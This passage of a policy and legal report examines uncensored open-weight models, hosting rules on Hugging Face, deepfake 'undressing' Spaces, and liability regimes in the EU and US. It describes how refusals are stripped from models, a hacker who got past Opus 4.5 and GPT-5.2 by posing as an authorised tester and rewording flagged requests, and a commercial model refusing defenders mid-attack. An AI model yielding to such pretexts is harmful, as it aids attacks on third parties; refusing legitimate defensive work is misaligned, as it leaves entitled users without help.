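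The rules don't ban uncensored models as such. Lin and colleagues treat uploading one as a breach of the policy. But Stokel-Walker (2026) points out in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the AI publication Transformer, that removing a model's safeguards doesn't necessarily mean designing it for attacks. Stokel-Walker's reading fits the words "designed to" better.

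The policy is stricter about child sexual exploitation material and pro-terror material. Before uploading anything, users must take appropriate steps to minimise the risk that others could use it to generate either kind, whatever its maker's purpose. Hugging Face could apply the same requirement to hacking, but it would then have to decide which steps are appropriate for a model that can write exploits, and many ordinary coding models would raise the same question.

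### Uneven enforcement

Hugging Face doesn't try to stop people publishing uncensored models and acts only when users report them, according to Lin and colleagues. In July 2026 the site had more than 6,500 models tagged as uncensored, Stokel-Walker reports.

In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. The same account kept another uncensored version on the site, which users can download after accepting conditions. Its maker says it refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. If the two models behave alike, the removal mainly made the uploader use a more discreet name.

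The policy explains only part of the difference, because models openly built for cyberattacks also stayed up. One GLM-5.3 derivative from another account is described as built for offensive cybersecurity, and its makers claim to have tested it on writing ransomware and programs that record what a victim types. This appears to be a deliberate breach of the rule. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one such model and left others.

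Hugging Face's record on sexual deepfakes is similar, although the rule is clearer. Its policy forbids sexual content made without explicit consent. In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* described one user with more than a dozen adapters for making nude images of prominent people in and around politics, including sitting members of Congress. None of the adapters had an age check, and their filenames showed that they were for a model used mainly to generate pornography.

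Transformer and 404 Media, a technology news site, had already found hundreds of similar tools in 2025. Some of the models they reported were still up more than a week later, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. Hugging Face eventually removed some of them, but most of the accounts still existed a year later. When a host waits for reports and then deletes individual files, the same people can upload more.

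Hugging Face has sometimes removed harmless-looking models while keeping near-identical ones. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that, while Joe Biden was US president, the company took down models that imitated the Chinese president singing but kept ones that did the same for Biden. A co-founder who removed one of the Xi models cited the licence of the underlying software and a rule against impersonation without consent. Both reasons seem to apply to the Biden models too.

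### Applications that undress people

The best evidence about what happens on a host's own computers comes from *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin's 2026 study for the European watchdog AI Forensics. They collected the most popular Spaces for 14 kinds of generative task and had a language model read the code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% checked their outputs in any way, and none checked the prompts or pictures that users submitted.

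Missing checks would matter less if the underlying models refused to undress people. The researchers gave nine leading image-editing models an AI-generated picture of a person and a six-word request to make the person topless, and seven complied. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse this kind of request, according to Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*.

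Bouchaud and Semenzin set up their own image-editing Spaces to find out what people ask for. The Spaces recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they received 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. About 73% were sexual, and 83% of those were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualise someone in the submitted picture. About 53 of the sexual requests (6.7%) targeted a minor. Only 3.6% of requests featured recognisable people, so rules that protect celebrities would miss most of the apparent targets.

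Bouchaud and Semenzin consider 73% a lower bound because they didn't advertise their Spaces as sexual, but that is uncertain. Every request failed, so some people probably reworded theirs and tried again. The researchers kept no account records to show how many people were involved, and they couldn't tell how many of the pictures showed real people. Still, dozens of requests to sexualise minors in one week make the danger foreseeable to the host.

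The findings drew political attention within days. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Sarah El Haïry, the French high commissioner for children, referred the matter to the European Commission, the police reporting service Pharos and the media regulator Arcom. In the United States, Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on Congress's Joint Economic Committee, asked Hugging Face how it reviews Spaces, how many it has removed, and what part it thinks the host, the Space's operator and the model's developer should each play in preventing misuse (Joint Economic Committee, 2026).

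According to Hassan's letter, Hugging Face reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers use, but said it could not technically filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. On August 5, AI Forensics announced a prototype that automatically tests whether an application can produce non-consensual intimate images, and which the group had run on Spaces. This may get around Hugging Face's objection, because the host would test each application instead of monitoring everyone's traffic. The host would need to know how often the test wrongly flags harmless image editors, and to repeat it when an operator changes the code.

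### Civitai and the payment companies

Civitai once allowed models of real people as long as nobody used them for sexual images. In 2025 it banned the models themselves because of pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The new rule is easier to enforce because a moderator can often tell whom a model depicts from its name and sample pictures, whereas Civitai couldn't see what users did with a model after downloading it.

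Payment companies can act faster than a regulator because a site that can't take card payments may lose most of its income, and the companies don't have to show that anyone broke the law. But they don't have to give reasons or hear appeals either, and they may care more about their own reputation than about the people in the pictures. Their pressure could also lead hosts to remove lawful erotic art, and it has little effect on a host that doesn't need card payments from its users.

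Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. That is about 15% of the 34,439 "Celebrity" models that Hawkins and colleagues had found on Civitai in December 2024, and Civitai probably had more by the time of the ban. The ban didn't eliminate the models, but most of them don't seem to have moved to Hugging Face, the obvious alternative. Some of the rest may have gone to sites where nobody has counted them.

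### What the law requires of hosts

In the EU, hosts' main duties come from the Digital Services Act. A host isn't liable for illegal material that a user stores with it unless the host knows about the material and fails to act quickly. It must accept reports of illegal content from anyone, decide on each report carefully, and explain any removal to the uploader. Governments can't require it to monitor everything its users upload.

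This procedure works best when the file itself is illegal, which may be true of an adapter trained to produce images of a particular abused child. Once someone reports such a file, the host knows what it is and has to act. An uncensored text model is usually legal to publish, so a report doesn't oblige the host to do anything, however dangerous the model might be. The host can still remove it under its own terms.

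A broader duty in the Act would suit uncensored models better. Very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services, including some that come from legal material. Hugging Face probably falls short of that threshold, since it has 18 million developers worldwide, although the Act also counts visitors without accounts. The Commission recently applied the "very large" label to ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox, bringing the total to 28 companies, according to Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*.

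Even that duty may achieve little without enforcement. In late 2025 and early 2026, people used the Grok chatbot on X, which the stricter rules already cover, to undress children in photographs. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that this produced at least 23,000 abusive images of children. Vergnolle argues that the Act's risk rules should have helped prevent this, and asks whether Europe needs more AI regulation or better enforcement of the rules it already has.

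The EU's ban on AI systems that produce such images offers another way to hold platforms responsible. Stan describes the concern that the ban will miss tools hosted upstream on Hugging Face. That seems right for many stored files, since a model alone may not count as an AI system. It is less convincing for Spaces, which combine a model with an interface. For Spaces, the harder question is whether Hugging Face or the Space's author has put the system on the market.

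American law protects hosts more strongly. Under Section 230 of the Communications Act, courts can't treat a website as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The law also protects sites that remove objectionable material in good faith, so a host doesn't risk its immunity by moderating. Section 230 doesn't block federal criminal prosecutions or intellectual property claims.

How Section 230 applies to model files is unsettled. A host could argue that weights are information from a user, like a document or a video. A victim could reply that the claim is about a dangerous product or the host's own design choices, not anything the host published. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let parents sue Snapchat's owner over a feature that displayed a user's speed, because the claim was about the app's design. A victim might make a similar argument about Hugging Face's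 search and ranking, though courts have often treated arranging users' content as part of publishing.

Section 230 immunity looks weakest for Spaces, where the host's service helps generate each picture on request. A court could find that the host partly created the picture, in which case the immunity would not apply. The Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request, but this requirement appears not to cover an adapter that could make such images, because the adapter is not an image.

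In June, Transformer reported that neither the United States nor Britain had explicitly banned distributing tools for making sexual deepfakes, though Britain had passed a ban that was awaiting implementation. Making the tools illegal may do more than changing the rules for hosts, because hosts would then have a clear reason to act on reports.

### Whether removal works

A platform can't recall copies of a model that people have already made. 10a Labs argues that repackaged copies remain available in other accounts, in other formats and on other hosts after the original is deleted. Someone determined to get a well-known model will probably succeed.

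But most people aren't that determined, and application builders seem to choose whatever is easiest. Of the 1,643 applications that 10a Labs found, 499 (30%) use models from the Dolphin family. 10a Labs attributes this mainly to Ollama offering Dolphin by default, which lets a programmer add it with one command.

If Ollama stopped listing Dolphin, a programmer could still install a copy from Hugging Face by hand. Some would, and others would switch to a different uncensored model or give up. The data can't show how many would do each, because 10a Labs observed what builders chose when everything was available. But the data do suggest that a regulator should care more about one default listing than about hundreds of obscure files.

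The same reasoning applies to criminals. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that this is different from offering the finished model to everyone. If Hugging Face deleted its uncensored copies of GLM-5.3, a professional gang would lose little, but an inexperienced attacker might not know where else to find one.

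A host could also make removal more thorough. When Hugging Face deletes a model, it could use base-model tags to find the model's copies and review them together. It could also block identical files by comparing their digital fingerprints. But compressing a file changes its fingerprint, and comparing weights would also flag harmless models derived from the same base. The host would therefore still have to test whether a suspected copy refuses harmful requests. None of this would reach copies on other sites unless hosts shared their lists of removed models.

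### Security teams and researchers

Security teams and safety researchers can have good reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse. Woodward accepts that unrestricted models help professionals investigate vulnerabilities, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese report on the Transformer investigation. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who created the free tool for removing refusals, says most demand comes from legitimate research. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and the share of malicious applications on GitHub varies too much between studies to settle whether he is right.

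Hugging Face encountered the problem with refusals while responding to an attack on its own network. In July 2026 it disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken in, using tens of thousands of automated actions. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026) says the company first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but that didn't work. *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that it used the open-weight GLM-5.2 after a commercial model refused.

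The episode gives defenders a concrete reason to distrust a developer's refusals, which can block their work in the middle of an attack. But it is a stronger argument for open weights than for uncensored derivatives, because Hugging Face used Z.AI's own GLM-5.2 rather than a modified version. A security company with technical staff could also remove a model's refusals without posting the result on a public site.

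Researchers disagree about what this means for hosts. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that the benefits of uncensored models outweigh their risks. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped others develop the most common way of removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn". He says he wants something between models that developers fully control and models with almost no limits.

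A host might let anyone publish an uncensored version of a small model, but put an access gate on one made from a base model that has shown dangerous hacking ability, so that only verified accounts could download it. Most security teams would keep their access but lose some privacy, and investigators would have a record of downloads. The surviving GLM-5.3 derivative has a much weaker gate, which only requires users to accept conditions.

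Heavy liability would push hosts to remove too many models. A host gains almost nothing from any single free model but could lose a lawsuit over it, so it would be safer to delete whatever looks risky. Automated filters would make this worse, because uncensored models are so rare that even an accurate scanner would also flag many ordinary ones. Small developers and people who write about sex, violence or politics would be least able to contest a mistake.

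Filtering by name would also make it harder for researchers and ordinary users to tell which models lack safeguards. Makers of uncensored models mostly label them openly, which is how 10a Labs found them, but they would choose neutral names if a host deleted everything called "uncensored".

### Redistributors as a separate target

The people who remove refusals from models are mostly not the people who repackage the results. 10a Labs found at least 1,011 redistributors of uncensored models, and only 24% of the original producers also redistributed. A rule that covered only modifiers would miss most redistributors, even though a handful of redistributors make about half of the compressed copies that people can run at home.

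Redistributors also differ in whether they seek out uncensored models. The account Triangle104 chose models whose names or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored". RichardErkhov, another large redistributor, converts models of every kind, and uncensored copies are only about 1.4% of its collection. (10a Labs gives the share as 6%, so its percentages for individual accounts are rough.) Unlike someone who seeks out uncensored models, the operator of an automated conversion service may not know they are spreading them.

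Hosts could require large conversion services to copy the original model's warnings and access gate, and to withdraw a copy when the host removes the original. Software could handle both tasks without the redistributor having to understand the model. A host could also block uploads from accounts that keep republishing removed models. Because so few accounts make most of the conversions, a small staff could enforce these rules, though new redistributors might take over.

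### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, in a deal due to close in 2027. The price is about 86 times Hugging Face's annualised revenue of $150 million (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promises that the site will stay open to models from every developer, and says Nvidia can help improve the site's safety and its evaluation of models.

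Nvidia sells the chips people use to train and run these models, so it benefits when open models spread and has a reason to keep restrictions light. But it has far more to lose than Hugging Face from a large fine or a hostile Congress, and it couldn't plausibly claim that it can't afford to moderate.

Testing models would cost such an owner little. Lin and colleagues judged it infeasible to test every language model on the site, partly because each takes at least ten minutes to install. That is true for a university team, but at the GPU rental price used earlier, ten minutes for each of three million models would cost about $1.7 million, or roughly 1% of Hugging Face's current revenue. The real figure could be many times higher, because large models need several GPUs and the tests also take time. A host could start with the roughly 98,000 models that have more than 100 downloads each, which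 would cost about $54,000 at ten minutes apiece.

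## Who pays when a modified model causes harm?

Fines go to the state, so they do not compensate a person harmed by a modified model. Regulators also require tests, warnings or removals, but these are meant to prevent harm. To get compensation afterwards, the victim usually has to sue.

The two systems overlap, because a court deciding whether a company was careless may look at what regulators expected of it. Hacker and Holweg think European judges will use the AI Act this way. In some countries, including Germany and the Netherlands, a victim can also sue over the breach of a law that protects individuals, and Hacker and Holweg count the AI Act as such a law. But a modifier who stays below the EU's one-third threshold has few duties under the Act to breach.

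One of the options Williams and colleagues compare is to clarify how existing liability law applies to modifiers. This would keep regulation narrow, but they warn that it may not reduce the risks enough.

### What a negligence claim has to prove

Negligence is the usual legal claim for harm caused by carelessness. In American and English law, the victim has to show that the defendant owed them a duty to take reasonable care and breached it, and that the breach caused the harm.

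A court deciding causation first asks whether the harm would have happened without the model. If an attacker would have succeeded just as easily with a search engine, the model didn't cause the harm. The victim must also show that the careless act itself caused the harm. For example, if a developer never tested what its model could do without its refusals, but the test would have found nothing alarming, then skipping it didn't cause the harm.

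The court then asks whether the harm was foreseeable enough to hold the defendant liable. Another person's deliberate act can break the chain of causation, and harm from a modified model often involves two such acts, since one person removes the model's refusals and a criminal then uses the result. The base developer will argue that either act breaks the chain.

That argument is weaker if the defendant had a duty to guard against the act that caused the harm. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), a US appeals court held a landlord liable for an attack on a tenant in a shared hallway, because the landlord knew of earlier crimes in the building and had let security decline. A base developer likewise knows that people will remove its model's refusals.

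But foreseeability may not be enough to make a developer liable. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gun makers owed no duty of care to people shot with illegally obtained handguns, because the link between the makers and the shootings was too remote. Base developers similarly have no control over the strangers who download their weights. However, they do control what goes into the model, and Hacker and Holweg cite an Ohio case in which the court accepted that failing to design against a foreseeable misuse can make a product defective.

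A modifier who removed a safeguard meant to stop a criminal has less room to blame that criminal for the harm. A host's legal position can change when someone reports a harmful file. In 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google had to act once it knew that its automatic search suggestions were defamatory. Hacker and Holweg would apply the same principle to people who modify AI models or offer them to the public. A company that runs a modified model can respond to a complaint by adding a filter, but someone who has only published the weights can't.

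Victims of hacking face another obstacle in the United States, where courts are often reluctant to allow negligence claims between strangers for purely financial losses.

### Product liability in the EU

Under product liability, the victim has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Earlier products stay under the old rules, which left it unclear whether software was a product. According to the new directive's preamble, software is a product whether it runs on a device or over the internet, and AI providers count as manufacturers.

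National governments have until December 9, 2026 to write the directive into their own laws, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Governments often miss such deadlines, and a directive doesn't by itself allow one private party to sue another. A victim in a country that is late would have to rely on that country's existing law, although judges must interpret it in line with the directive as far as they can.

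A person who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then puts it on the market becomes its manufacturer. That could make modifiers liable, but only for defects in the part they changed.

The directive is less clear about which changes are substantial. It refers to other product safety law, and Hacker and Holweg argue that for AI this should mean the AI Act, so that a new provider under the Act is also a new manufacturer. In their view, someone who removes safeguards by changing a model's weights has made a substantial modification, however little computing it took. Under the European Commission's one-third rule, a change that took so little computing would not make someone a new provider. If a court agreed that new providers are new manufacturers but applied the Commission's threshold, makers of uncensored models would escape both product liability and the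 AI Act.

Under the EU's general product safety rules, a change that increases risk is substantial only if the original maker's risk assessment did not foresee it. Oddly, a base developer that had carefully assessed uncensored versions of its model could therefore keep the people who made those versions from counting as manufacturers.

A company can also be a manufacturer without modifying anything. The definition quoted by DataGuidance, a legal information service, includes anyone who has a product designed or presents themselves as its maker by putting their name on it. Venice seems to fit, since it commissioned its uncensored model from Dolphin and gave it the Venice name.

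### The exemption for open-source software

The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who gives away an uncensored model would probably be exempt. But the IAPP (2024), an association of privacy professionals, notes that providing software in exchange for personal data sometimes counts as commercial, so a supplier can lose the exemption without charging money. A model whose licence restricts its use, as Llama's does, may not qualify as open source.

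Under the directive, a company that builds the hobbyist's model into a commercial product answers for the model's defects. This is one of the directive's more useful features for modified models, because it puts the cost on someone who chose the model and earns money from it. A business that adopts an uncensored derivative would have a financial reason to test it first.

The base developer's liability is harder to predict. Z.AI gives away its weights but also sells access to its models, so a court could treat the release as commercial. Z.AI could then argue that the model was safe when it left the company's control and that the modifier introduced the defect. A victim would reply that the model was defective from the start because anyone could remove its refusals for a few dollars.

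Even a successful claim under the directive covers only death and personal injury, damage to consumers' property, and lost or corrupted consumer data. Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, so a woman depicted in a sexual deepfake might get some compensation if she has a diagnosis. She would have to rely on national law on negligence and personal rights for the damage to her reputation or privacy. A company that loses money in a cyberattack gets nothing under the directive.

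### Proving whose change caused the harm

Hacker and Holweg suggest comparing the original model with the modified one to decide who caused the harm. If the original doesn't produce the harmful output in a statistically significant share of tests, only the modifier is liable. If it does, the original's developer is liable. If both the developer and the modifier contributed, the victim may be able to claim the whole loss from either.

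Open-weight models are well suited to this test because anyone can download and run the original. For uncensored models, though, the result depends heavily on how the tester asks. Given a plain request, the original will usually refuse and the modified copy will comply, which puts all the blame on the modifier. But Fasano and colleagues usually got past GLM-5.3's own safeguards with simple techniques. A tester who used those techniques on the original could find the base developer liable as well. The comparison also leaves out the base developer's role in supplying the dangerous knowledge, because it measures only what each model will answer.

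Victims still have to prove their case, but the directive lets courts presume a defect or a causal link in some technically complex cases. Hacker and Holweg regard this as a far-reaching change for machine learning. Victims who sue under national negligence law get no such help. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make those claims easier to prove, then withdrew it. Hacker and Holweg want it revived because, when several companies and individuals are involved in one model, a victim may be unable to show who was at fault.

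### What American bills would change

The United States has no general federal law on AI liability, so victims mostly rely on state law. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that California legislators dropped the liability provisions from SB 53 in 2025 after lobbying by technology companies.

The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, deals most directly with modified models. It would let victims sue over careless design, poor warnings, broken promises about a product, or a defect that makes it unreasonably dangerous. The developer would be liable for such a defect even if it had taken every possible care. The bill covers financial loss, damage to reputation and mental anguish, which the EU directive largely leaves out.

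A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system or runs it for others. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, the bill would treat a deployer who substantially modifies a system as its developer. But the bill counts a change as substantial only if the original developer did not authorise it and could not reasonably have anticipated it. Apache and MIT licences authorise modification, and every open-weight developer can anticipate that people will remove a model's refusals. The bill's main rule for modifiers might therefore not cover removing refusals, which is the best-known kind of modification.

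A victim could also argue that someone who fine-tunes a model to remove its refusals is the developer of the new version, because anyone who designs a system is a developer under the bill, and the bill defines "design" to include fine-tuning.

The narrow definition of "substantial modification" would also hurt base developers. They would escape strict liability only for harm "solely caused" by such a modification, and removing a model's refusals might not qualify as one. Even so, the victim would have to show that the original model was defective when the developer released it. A claim of careless design would usually require proof of a reasonable alternative, which is difficult when nobody can make weights tamper-proof. Filtering virus research out of the training data might count as a reasonable alternative. If the model was used for hacking, the only effective alternative may have been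 to keep the weights private.

If the original developer is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the deployer could have to pay instead. An American company running a Qwen derivative might then pay for Alibaba's mistakes and have to seek reimbursement from Alibaba. The bill would require foreign developers to appoint an American agent to receive lawsuits, but that would not make them pay a judgment.

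More recently, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy proposed the SAFE AI Act, which would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Violations would carry civil penalties, and states could adopt stronger rules (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). Neither source mentions modified models.

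The word "unintended" fits an AI agent that breaks into another company's computers without instructions. It fits an uncensored model less well, because the criminal who asks for malware intends to get it. But the base developer didn't intend that, so its liability could depend on whose intention counts. The law would also have to specify whether a derivative still counts as one of the base developer's "models". Hashim and colleagues describe two rival bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, as ways to evaluate and block dangerous models before release, and mention no liability rules in either.

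Other drafts are broader. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were considering a duty of care for AI companies together with an override of state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A federal duty would establish the first element of a negligence claim against any company it covered. But if the override also reached state liability law, victims could lose claims they have now. Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft would create new liability for developers and deployers, according to a legal alert on Mondaq. It would also repeal hosts' Section 230 protection after two years, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg.

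The current Congress ends in early January 2027. Sponsors of any bill that hasn't passed by then will have to introduce it again.

### Dividing a $5 million loss

Suppose an attacker uses an uncensored model to disable a hospital's equipment, leaving a patient with a permanent injury and losses of $5 million. The police never find the attacker. A court decides that the base developer was 20% at fault for releasing the model without proper tests, the modifier 70% for removing its refusals, and the host 10% for ignoring reports about the modified version. The modifier is an individual who has $20,000.

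The modifier's share is $3.5 million, but $3.48 million of that can't be collected from the modifier, whatever the court orders. The liability rule determines who bears that loss.

| Rule | Base developer pays | Modifier pays | Host pays | Patient receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the modifier is liable | $0 | $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 |
| Each pays its own share | $1 million | $20,000 | $500,000 | $1.52 million |
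| Any party can have to pay the whole | $3.32 million | $20,000 | $1.66 million | $5 million |
| The same, but the host is immune | $4.98 million | $20,000 | $0 | $5 million |
| Strict liability on the base developer | $4.98 million | $20,000 | $0 | $5 million |
| Own shares, with a safe harbour for the base developer | $0 | $20,000 | $500,000 | $520,000 |

In the third row, the developer and the host divide the shortfall in proportion to their fault. In the fifth row, the developer pays the patient in full and then recovers what it can from the modifier.

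If only the modifier is liable, base developers and hosts lose nothing by releasing and sharing weights. When a modifier with $20,000 causes $5 million in harm, the patient bears 99.6% of the loss. The rule is also a poor deterrent, because that modifier can't lose more than $20,000 even if the harm comes to $500 million.

Fault-based liability with separate shares is easier to defend. A base developer that takes reasonable precautions before release can expect to pay nothing, so it still has good reason to test an uncensored version of its model but little reason to keep a harmless model private. However, the patient receives less than a third of the loss, and that amount would fall to $770,000 if the court assigned half the fault to the absent attacker.

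Joint and several liability allows a victim to collect the whole sum from any liable party. The EU directive uses it when several businesses are liable for the same damage. Hacker and Holweg note that European non-discrimination law also uses it, and doesn't require fault. The AI LEAD Act is confusing because it would make a developer and a deployer "jointly and severally liable", but only for the portion of the harm that each one caused. This patient might collect $5 million under the first half of that rule, but only $1.52 million under the second.

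Joint liability is best for the patient, but it can be harsh on the defendants who can be made to pay. If the base developer is in China and won't pay, a host with 10% of the fault owes $4.98 million. Developers would have to budget for harm caused by the carelessness of people they don't know.

### Strict liability for the largest developers

The Future of Life Institute (2026) has written model legislation that would make frontier developers strictly liable. The institute argues that developers should have a powerful incentive to make models safe before release. The bill would allow class actions, give victims six years to sue after discovering an injury, and ban contracts that require someone else to cover the developer's costs. A developer could not, for example, use its licence to pass these costs to a company that fine-tuned the model.

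Strict liability avoids an argument about which precautions were reasonable. It also gives developers a reason to look for dangers that regulators haven't thought of.

The objection to strict liability is that the developer pays the same amount whether it was careful or careless. Care lowers the chance of a claim, but perhaps not by much for open weights, because anyone can remove the safeguards. The surest way to avoid paying is then to stop releasing weights. A developer that sees a one in ten chance of a case like this one has an expected cost of $100,000 if it pays only its own share, and $498,000 under strict liability. Meta could afford either, but a single judgment might force a university laboratory to close.

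Limiting strict liability to frontier developers, as the model bill does, would exempt the laboratory. It would not help people harmed by image adapters, because those adapters are rarely built on frontier models. It would help other victims only if the developer has assets where they can sue.

### Safe harbours

The RISE Act, a Senate bill sponsored by Cynthia Lummis, would give AI developers a safe harbour, meaning protection from lawsuits if they meet stated conditions, for errors their products make when professionals use them. To qualify, developers would have to publish information of the kind in a model card, which the bill defines as a public document covering training data, test methods, intended uses and known limits. Doctors and lawyers who relied on the product would stay liable to their patients and clients.

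VentureBeat reports that the immunity would not apply to non-professional use, fraud or knowing misrepresentation. It would therefore be unlikely to help the base developer in the hospital case. It also suits derivatives poorly in general, because the original model's card may be wrong about a version someone else has fine-tuned. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose AI Futures Project advised on the draft and tentatively endorses it, also objects that a company could keep its specifications secret by accepting liability.

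A safe harbour for open-weight developers would need different conditions. A legislature could protect a developer that had tested its model with the refusals removed, let outsiders check the results, and released the model only if the danger was low. The developer would gain certainty, but the patient could not collect the developer's $1 million and would receive $520,000. That trade looks reasonable only if the tests are good enough to make such cases rare.

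### Compulsory insurance

Insurance could pay the patient without making the base developer or the host cover the modifier's share. Most countries require drivers to have insurance because a driver can easily cause more damage than they could pay for. If a modifier had $3.5 million of cover, the insurer would pay the modifier's full share, and the patient would receive $5 million even if each party paid only for its own fault.

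The difficulty with insurance is its price. If one published derivative in 10,000 led to a $3.5 million claim, an insurer would need to charge at least $350 per derivative, before its own costs. A company selling a medical chatbot could easily pay that, but someone who spent $2.50 removing a model's refusals probably wouldn't. An insurer might also refuse to cover an uncensored model at any price, or exclude deliberate removal of safeguards from the policy.

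Insurance is more practical for base developers and for companies that sell modified models. An insurer could reward safer developers by charging less for models that resist tampering or that outside auditors have tested. But insurers usually base prices on past claims, and there are few confirmed cases of harm from modified text models. Early premiums would be partly guesswork, and high ones could keep small developers from releasing weights at all.

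Many countries run a fund that pays the victims of uninsured drivers, financed by other drivers' premiums. A similar fund for AI could cover the modifier's $3.48 million shortfall. Large developers and hosts could contribute according to their revenue, which would spread the cost of the worst cases without ruining the one company a victim managed to sue. Careful companies would be paying for other people's uncensored models, so the fund would need the right to recover money from any modifier who could be found. It would also have to decide whether a Chinese developer that earns nothing in the country should contribute, and how to make it do so.

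## Could the law act on harmful use and leave the models alone?

In the hospital example, the attacker was most to blame, but the police never found them. Some companies and researchers think the law should leave the models alone and focus on catching such attackers and making their crimes harder to commit.

Supporters of regulating harmful use point out that a file of weights does nothing until somebody runs it. A rule about the model would burden its lawful users along with the criminals, and would come too late for weights people have already downloaded. A law against fraud applies whichever model the fraudster used, including closed models and future ones.

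The security writer Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, adds that a model often can't tell a crime from legitimate work. The hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 told the models he was doing an authorised security test. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he reworded the request. Uren calls keeping dangerous models from criminals "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to focus on better security.

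This reasoning is weakest for models built for abuse, such as those the new British offence covers, because they have no innocent users to protect.

### Measuring the added risk

Whether policing use is enough depends partly on how much harm open models add. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps, based on methods from computer security, for estimating this marginal risk.

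An analyst starts by naming a specific threat and who would carry it out, because a lone hacker and a government agency have different resources. The next two steps are to establish how much of this harm already happens without open models and which defences, such as spam filters or criminal laws, already limit it. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models would add to the harm despite those defences. The last two steps are to consider how easily people could defend against the added harm and to state the uncertainties and assumptions.

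The framework has no formula, but an example with invented numbers shows how it works. Suppose phone scammers defraud 1,000 people a year, and open voice-cloning models would raise that to 1,300, an added risk of 300 victims. If banks could prevent 250 of the extra cases by delaying unusual transfers, the models would still add 50 victims a year, and customers would face the delays. A regulator could compare those harms with the drawbacks of restricting the models.

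The result also depends on what the model is compared with. An uncensored model may add a lot to what a search engine offers but little to what a closed model with weak safeguards offers. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe. They found that six of seven earlier studies of misuse had left steps incomplete, so those studies could not show on their own that open models had increased the risk. The framework leaves out the benefits of releasing a model, so it isn't enough on its own to determine whether a developer should release one.

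### Why deepfakes and hacking get different answers

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to sexual deepfakes and to the automated search for software flaws.

| Step | Sexual deepfakes of real people | Automated search for software flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Individuals and online groups target public figures or people they know | Hackers, from individuals to states, find flaws faster |
| Existing risk | Photoshop and face-swapping tools; one Telegram bot had produced over 100,000 images | Attackers already have automated tools and need only one flaw |
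| Existing defences | Platforms can remove images | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws, defenders' own searches |
| Added risk in early 2024 | Considerable, because fine-tuned models let non-experts depict a chosen person | Low, with no known successful use of open models by attackers |
| Ease of defence | Hard | Easier, because defenders can use the same models on their own systems |
| Main assumption | Models already released will stay in circulation | Defenders will keep better access to the best tools |

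The answers differ mainly because some potential victims can protect themselves better than others. A software company can use an open model to find and fix a flaw before anyone attacks, but a woman with photographs online has no equivalent defense.

The deepfake result doesn't support leaving all models alone. Kapoor and colleagues thought it was generally infeasible to stop ordinary image models from spreading, since many run on a phone or laptop, but they considered a crackdown on models tailored to sexual deepfakes both feasible and justified.

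The hacking result needs updating because GLM-5.3 now comes close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits. Confirmed attacks are still rare, and defenders can also use GLM-5.3, but the added risk is probably no longer low for organisations that are slow to install security updates.

### Governments and companies that favour open weights

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, adopted a cautious version of this view and advised against restricting open weights at that time. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence of marginal risk, evaluate it, and be ready to act if the risk grew.

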